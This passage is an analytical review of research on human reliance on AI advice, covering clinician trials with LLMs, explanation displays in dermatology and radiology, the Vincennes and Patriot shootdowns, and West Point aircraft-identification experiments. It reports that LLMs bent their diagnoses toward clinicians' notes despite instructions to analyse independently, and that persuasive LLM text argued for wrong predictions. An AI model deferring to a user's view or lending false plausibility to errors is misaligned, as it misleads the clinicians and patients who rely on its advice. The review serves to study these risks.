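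The physicians' median score was only slightly higher with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% when the researchers gave it the cases using a prompt they had refined in advance.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians wrote poorer prompts. Only 16% of them used an LLM at least weekly. They may also have rejected good suggestions, but the trial did not record their answers before they saw the advice, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

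Later trials have mostly found a benefit. In one that tested decisions about treatment and testing instead of diagnosis, 92 physicians did significantly better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources alone, according to NEJM Clinician. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians using GPT-4 took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. It also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with an LLM outperformed unaided clinicians on average, though the effects varied widely and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

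Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh's cases and scoring with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They used a detailed prompt to make GPT-4 analyse each case separately from the clinician, then summarise where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after seeing the AI's response. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

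Everett and colleagues credit the design of the collaboration, since both the unaided clinicians and the AI alone scored about the same as in Goh's trial. That is plausible, but their clinicians were also more used to generative AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly.

Clinicians who saw the AI's view first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), although they were no better at listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. This seems to conflict with the advice to radiologists to form their own reading first. One possible reason is that the AI's opinion was less independent, and so less useful, when it went second. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered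 first.

Seeing the AI's advice first is also safest when the AI is usually right, as it was here. Still, among the clinicians who gave their own answer first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, though they rose in 52.

### Natural errors, counted one by one

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give the fullest account of who changed whose mind. They asked 46 physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions, then showed them the answer of an LLM system called CORA, with passages from the guidelines or textbook it had used. The physicians could then change their answers. CORA's errors were its own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the published counts allow a full breakdown of the 736 decisions:

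| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians were less accurate with its help than CORA was alone. They gave up 17 right answers because of wrong advice and kept 61 wrong answers when CORA had the right one. They therefore lost more than three times as much accuracy by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. If this also happened in Goh's trial, it would help explain why such a strong chatbot made so little difference.

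The two mistakes may not be equally serious for patients, and when a physician abandons a correct diagnosis, the software has made their judgement worse. Physicians were more likely to change their answer, for better or worse, when they thought a passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they switched in 77% of decisions if they thought a passage supported its answer, and in 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions with apparent support, and in 23 of 25 without it.

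Those last numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing but irrelevant passages may have been harder. Every physician also got a second look at the question, which might have improved some answers even without AI. The study used examination questions for which CORA had classified its sources as sufficient, so CORA's accuracy could be lower in a clinic.

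Less experienced physicians may gain the most from a chatbot's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from an LLM improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased lists removed much of this gain.

There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which the researchers took as evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. This result is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means the trial detected no systematic effect of the advice on the physicians' decisions, good or bad.

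### Training and confidence signals

Training is the most obvious remedy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that LLMs help physicians more if they have been trained in AI literacy. The main support is the earlier Pakistani trial, in which an LLM raised trained physicians' scores by 27.5 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), compared with 2 points in Goh's trial.

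But every physician in the Pakistani trial had the training, including those who worked without the LLM, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of the LLM, not the training. These physicians also started from 42.6%, while Goh's started from 74% and had less room to improve. Even after training, the physicians in the Pakistani trial scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone. The planted-error trial also had no untrained group. It shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent a large loss, but untrained physicians might have lost more. To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to randomise who receives it.

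Another approach is to tell physicians when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Everyone diagnosed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations, and chose whether to consult them. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two signals:

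1. A reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic starting expectation.
2. A rating for the particular case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Three LLMs from different families supplied the ratings, and the display used their average.

The physicians given the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

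The 7.6 points are also an average over cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each, roughly half of the estimated loss in the 2025 trial, with no change on the three sound ones. But if the signals made physicians more suspicious of everything, so that they gained 20 points on flawed cases and lost 5 on sound ones, the average in this trial would be almost the same, at 7.5 points. In a clinic where the chatbot was wrong one time in ten, those signals would then lower the average score by 2.5 points.

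The traffic light is the more promising of the two signals because it can, in principle, raise suspicion only where the advice is wrong. But it works only if the other LLMs detect the error, and they may detect ChatGPT's natural errors less often than planted ones, since models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake. The light would then be green on a wrong diagnosis, and the physicians in Chanda's study were least likely to resist wrong advice when something on the screen appeared to support it. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would show how often this happens.

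## Skin and X-ray diagnosis: what explanations do

An explanation should let a doctor check a piece of advice herself, whereas a confidence rating suggests how far she should trust it. If software labels a mole as cancerous because its border is irregular, she can look at the border and has a reason to override the label if it is smooth. Designers therefore hope explanations will help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

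An explanation can also just make advice more convincing. People then follow more of it, whether it is right or wrong, and their accuracy rises as long as the AI is usually right. Experiments on skin photographs and radiology scans support this account more than they support the designers' hope.

### Four ways to show the same prediction

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays, each shown to different participants. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

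- **Prediction only:** the AI's diagnosis and its confidence in it.
- **Similar images:** other photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction.
- **Heat map:** colours over the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the prediction.
- **LLM text:** a written justification of the prediction by GPT-4V, an LLM that can also process images.

An image classifier made all the predictions. The LLM only justified them, so when the classifier was wrong, participants read an argument for the wrong diagnosis.

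The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The 153 primary care physicians, who are not skin specialists, had the harder task of typing their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Their photographs covered 34 skin conditions in total, and the AI was right on 79% of the photographs on average. In each group, some participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction and others answered afterwards. The main results come from those who answered before seeing it.

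### Lay people followed good and bad advice alike

With AI, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's own 83.3%. The average hides large changes in both directions, shown here in percentage points:

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
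| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The gain and the loss were both about one and a half times as large with LLM text as with the prediction alone. If people had used the text to check the prediction, the gain should have grown and the loss should have shrunk.

LLM text still had the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, LLM text would beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted to a weaker AI in the same way. The extra harm from LLM text when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy between the displays were not.

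One of the misleading explanations concerned a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled as melanoma. The LLM text described a mismatch between the two halves of the mole, which is a recognised warning sign. A lay person who checked would probably have agreed that the mole looked uneven, but could not have judged whether that much unevenness meant cancer. Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. LLM text had a particularly clear advantage over heat maps and similar images when the explanations were poor and the AI was right, which suggests that people responded more to the fluency of the text than to its content.

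Lay people's confidence rose by only about 1.5 points with AI. But when the AI was wrong, LLM text made their confidence match their accuracy less closely, so they were less able to tell which of their answers to doubt.

Accuracy rose by about 11 points on harmless moles. Half of the photographs showed these moles and the overall gain was 6 points, so accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point. The advice therefore mostly prevented false alarms and barely helped people recognise cancer.

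### Physicians resisted the errors, but also much of the good advice

Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first on 11.5% of the photographs. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and LLM text least (17.7 points), though that difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protects physicians against bad explanations.

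The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has deferred to the AI, but her accuracy does not change.

The physicians also made little use of the AI when it was right. With AI, their first choice was correct on about 33% of photographs. Even if the AI was right on all of those, the physicians would have put its diagnosis first on only 42% of the photographs it got right. They included it among their three diagnoses more often, on up to 75% of those photographs. Physicians who seldom put the AI's answer first will avoid most of its mistakes without having to recognise them.

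A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because they did the same task as the physicians. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure also counts people who did not know the answers. The AI was wrong on two or three photographs. A physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of those photographs about three times in four, and would then count as deferential.

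LLM text did improve the physicians' calibration. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with LLM text, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Better calibration could help in a clinic, because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, however, explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, which helps patients only when the system is reliable.

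### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

A 2026 experiment with specialists had a more encouraging result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases. Each case had a short patient description and one or two CT or MRI scans. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

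| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(Each range covers cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not.)

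Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also significantly more accurate than those who saw the short answer (by 7.2 points) or the list (by 9.7 points). The 7.2-point difference better measures what the reasoning added, because the 12.2-point difference includes the benefit of having a diagnosis from GPT-4 at all.

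Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. That is plausible in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, because radiologists usually followed the list's top diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. But radiologists followed about the same share of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the short answer. They also followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) as when it was sound (91%).

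The formats also changed GPT-4's diagnoses themselves. One patient had been blind in one eye for years and now had a mass behind that eye and others in her liver. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it correctly diagnosed an eye melanoma that had spread. When asked for a list, it put a different type of cancer first and left melanoma out.

GPT-4 gave one more right answer in 20 with step-by-step reasoning than with the short format. Radiologists followed right diagnoses about 90% of the time, so this alone could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points they gained in accuracy. The step-by-step format also gave three more right answers than the top diagnosis on the list, which could account for the whole difference in radiologists' accuracy between those two formats.

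Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer. They fairly point out that this analysis excludes the cases where advice made the most difference, but the evidence for the reasoning itself is still rather thin. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

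### Why the two experiments differ

Explanations from an LLM were the least helpful display for the physicians in Xu's study and the most helpful for the radiologists in Spitzer's. The AI was right about 80% of the time in both experiments, so its error rate cannot explain the difference, but chance might. The physicians did 8.1 points worse with LLM text than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The interval for the radiologists' 7.2-point gain starts at 0.3, so a benefit of a few points is compatible with both experiments.

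The explanations were also produced differently. GPT-4 produced the radiology diagnoses and the reasoning together, and its diagnoses were more often right when it reasoned step by step. In the skin experiment, the classifier had already made its prediction, so the LLM's explanation could change only how people reacted to that prediction.

Expertise and the type of case probably matter too. The radiologists were working in their own speciality, and much of the reasoning referred to facts they could quickly confirm in the written description, such as the patient's years of blindness. The primary care physicians had only a photograph and no medical history, and they nearly always failed at the task on their own. Judging an explanation takes much of the same knowledge as making the diagnosis, so the people who most need help are often the least able to check the explanation.

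Other research supports the idea that an explanation must be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

People may also treat an explanation as a substitute for the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw an AI's verdict on eight claims and could open two source documents for each. Participants accepted 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, and written explanations made no significant difference to these rates. But only about 56% of participants who had an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. The equivalent in medicine would be a doctor who reads the AI's description of a scan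 and looks less closely at the scan.

Researchers could find out which of these differences matters by showing specialists and non-specialists the same predictions, some right and some wrong, with and without the reasoning.

### Splitting the advice by type of data

Some medical AI systems combine several types of data, such as a scan and blood-test results, into one recommendation. A doctor might find the recommendation easier to check if she could see what the system concluded from each type. Mishra and colleagues tested this idea outside medicine in their used-car experiment. They independently varied whether people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, and whether they saw written explanations.

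When shown separate verdicts, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Explanations also increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice. Neither display made people better at telling correct advice from wrong.

Showing people separate verdicts made them worse at catching errors, especially when the verdicts matched. In those cases, people overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall verdict. Both verdicts came from the same LLM, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference to what people did.

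That last result is less worrying than it may sound, because the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts matched. A conflict was therefore not a sign of error, and nobody told participants how to interpret one. In a real system, conflicts may well predict mistakes. Doctors may also be better than amateur car buyers at judging each type of data for themselves. Before using this kind of display, a hospital would need to find out how often conflicting verdicts signal an error and tell its doctors.

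### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can leave the explanation unchanged and make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to interrupt automatic acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which such steps reduced over-reliance, though people often found the most effective ones frustrating. However, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

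*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's results from the start, while the other gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the results. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers, and they considered the AI less useful. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The additional step did not make them slower.

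Answering first therefore seems to reduce agreement with good and bad advice alike, whereas a persuasive explanation increases it. That should help if the person is more accurate than the AI. In this experiment the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and the radiologists who saw its results from the start did slightly better. Seeing the results early made very little difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

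Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Seeing the AI first increased the share of deferential lay people by about 8 points, but this was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with LLM text. Participants who saw the AI first did worse when the AI was wrong, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" for having clinicians answer first. That seems too strong when accuracy did not improve, although a hospital might still prefer this order if it needs independent human judgement to catch rare, serious errors. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers made a related suggestion that the user propose a diagnosis and the AI then point out other conditions to consider.

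When a clinician answers before a chatbot does, that answer can also change the chatbot's advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4's diagnoses overlapped more with the clinicians' when it received their answers along with the case, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (3.0 points in favour of seeing the AI's advice first, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

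Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this influence in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight LLMs. When an expert's notes included the right diagnosis, the LLMs listed it 20.4 points more often than they did alone, though some of that gain came from repeating the notes. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the LLMs listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the LLM that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested.

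The image-reading software in the Swedish mammography trial did not have this problem, because it scored the scans before the radiologists read them. A clinician using a chatbot can get the same protection by writing her answer down where the chatbot cannot read it. She can then ask the chatbot to compare the two opinions only after it has given its own.

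## Identifying aircraft: two air-defence disasters and an experiment with cadets

A doctor can often write down her own opinion before she looks at the software's, but an air-defence crew may have only minutes, or even seconds, to identify an approaching aircraft and decide whether to fire. The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot both track aircraft by radar and guide missiles towards them, and crews using each have shot down aircraft by mistake. In 1988 an Aegis crew fired because it held beliefs that the system's data contradicted, whereas in 2003 Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft because the system had misclassified them.

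### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and fighters. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and its route led towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

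The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the data that Aegis had recorded. They conflicted on three important points:

| | Aegis recordings | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III only, which any aircraft can send | Mode II as well, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
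| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending as it came close |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | Up to 450 knots |

A transponder is a device that answers a radar query with a code. Fogarty's team could not be certain where the military code came from, but they offered a likely explanation:

1. The sailor in charge of identification selected the airliner on his console as it took off, and left it selected for almost 90 seconds.
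2. His code reader covered only a chosen area, which did not move with the aircraft. It stayed on Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away.
3. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship.
4. He took the code for the airliner's and reported a possible F-14 to the rest of the crew.

Another sailor then labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the timetable for a matching scheduled flight but found none, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in another time zone and the flight was late.

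The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the sailor who made most of them had a readout that showed the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor or listeners had confused altitude with distance. The distance was falling, from 15 miles to 14 to 13, and someone who heard only the numbers could have taken them for thousands of feet.

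The crew's memories could not settle the matter. One sailor clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the recordings show that the aircraft fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Other people could have caught the mistake. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the same altitude data on his console but did not check it. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens that he and the captain shared could not show altitude. One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

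The crew also had good reason to be alarmed. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The aircraft was flying towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilots were busy and not listening to the emergency channel. Even so, some of the crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, identified the same aircraft as a commercial flight, and their captain judged it not to be a threat. His ship was not under attack from gunboats, which may have made it easier for him to judge calmly.

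### Whether Aegis "correctly identified" the airliner

Many accounts present Flight 655 as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that the crew rejected this output. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* gave a similar account within weeks of the shootdown, reporting leaked findings that blamed the sailors for misreading the radar data.

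The official investigation supports the claim that the data were accurate, but not the claim that Aegis identified an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior officer in the US armed forces, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was a matter for human judgement. An operator gave the aircraft its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy".

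The transponder signal was not conclusive either. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout, but fighters can send one too, and Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used civilian codes and followed civilian routes. The recordings fitted an airliner better than an attacking fighter, but someone still had to infer this from the data.

Flight 655 is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no automated judgement to reject. They failed to use accurate data and mostly trusted one another instead. Their first mistake was a little like automation bias, because the sailor believed a code on one display although the main system had recorded no such signal from that aircraft.

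### Whether accurate beliefs would have changed the decision

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false beliefs mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

Crowe thought that the captain would probably have fired even without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it in the same way. On this view, the crew needed convincing evidence that the aircraft was not a fighter to hold fire.

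Crowe's argument is strong for the transponder code, because an attacker could send a civilian code or none. It is weaker for altitude, which Fogarty called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar, so an accurate report of a steady climb might have made him wait longer, though he had very little time left. All of these judgements come from senior American officers reviewing the conduct of American forces, and Fogarty's team had no access to the airliner's flight recorder or other evidence held by Iran.

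### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the pilot responded by bombing the system's radar. Patriot crews also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

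The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, carried out the official American review. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews describes the main findings of a public summary: Patriot had too much autonomy, its methods of telling friend from enemy worked poorly, and crews could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

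A crew can run Patriot at different levels of automation. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the software fires unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Army guidance made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to react. Crews trained with rote drills and learned to fire early and trust the system.

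In some of the 2003 incidents, though, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which requires human approval to fire, and a person approved firing at a target that the software had misidentified.

Researchers often cite the Patriot case as an example of automation bias. However, Jovchevski and colleagues' definition requires the operator to have had evidence that contradicted the machine. An operator who could see the aircraft only through Patriot's own data may have had little to check the label against. In that case, telling operators to be more sceptical would help less than connecting them to other sensors.

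Telling crews always to trust the machine more, or always to trust it less, would have helped in only one of these disasters. Crews have to recognise which information is reliable in each case, and the question is whether training can teach them this.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared future army officers with civilians on a simple aircraft-identification task. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. It worked as follows:

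1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit.
2. They then identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. The first five were easier. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.
3. After each answer, most participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The description said either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way.
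4. They could keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine they received no advice and had no chance to change.

The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice would be right, regardless of who the adviser was said to be or how well tested. Their main analysis covers only the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the picture against the guide.

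| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference is statistically significant, although the cadets' figure comes from only 20 rounds.

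### What the percentages measure

The public's 9.0% and 18.2% measure the same behaviour but have different denominators. The 9.0% is a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 18.2% comes from a statistical model of 870 rounds, from both groups, in which the advice was wrong. The second figure is about twice the first because the design made about half of the advice wrong. The same holds for the cadets' 3.9% and 8.3%. The model's figures are the better guide to what happens when the AI makes a mistake. Their 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets.

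The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

This is probably because "following" meant changing one's answer to match the advice. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to change, so she was counted as rejecting advice she agreed with. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. At that rate, they would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 rounds. Even if they had guessed at random, they would have disagreed with it in only about 129.

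Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than the public in this respect. These counts cannot support either conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues' measures would avoid the problem, because they include only the rounds in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

The same definition may understate the cadets' advantage, because a participant could switch to a wrong answer only if her first answer was right. The public got 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. If both groups did about as well in the timed rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. Some of the public's errors may also reflect uncertainty more than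 excessive trust, since someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to her answer.

### Whether the cadets judged the advice better

Cadets changed their answers less often overall than the public did, so they may simply have been more stubborn. Stubbornness would protect them from bad advice but also keep them from benefiting from good advice.

Kahn and colleagues point to a more encouraging sign. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group, much as the "AI" label made little difference to the doctors who read X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. (The study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, without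 explaining why, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages.)

The cadets' attention to testing was sensible, because a well-tested system should usually be more reliable. In this experiment, however, the "well tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets' response to testing does not show that they could tell right advice from wrong.

The cadets' mixed opinions about AI were also consistent with careful use. They were more likely than the public to see beneficial applications of AI, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

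### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result. They acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because nobody assigned the training at random. The two groups differed in many other ways:

- **Skill.** The cadets were much better at the practice task. The model adjusts for this and still finds a difference between the groups, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.
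- **Selection and motivation.** People who choose and win a place at West Point differ from other students before they arrive. They also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to take the task seriously.
- **Date.** The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the pictures, but three years of seeing AI make mistakes could affect how people treat its advice.
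- **Composition.** The cadets were 72% male and all attended one American academy. The public group was 43% male and came from nine countries.

The experiment also covers only part of what can go wrong. Participants could not make errors of omission, because they never had to notice something the AI had missed. They could also check the easier pictures against a guide, which is rarely possible for an officer who approves air strikes recommended by software. Their wrong answers harmed nobody, and they were not under fire.

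### A little knowledge of AI

The public group came from an earlier and much larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave the test to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Sweden and South Korea. They scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience of using it.

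People with a little background in AI relied on it most. After adjustment for other factors, the chance that people would change their answer when the AI gave advice was 20% for those with the lowest scores for AI background, 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

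The curve is only indirect evidence about automation bias, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. Its upper end is also uncertain because there were few real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

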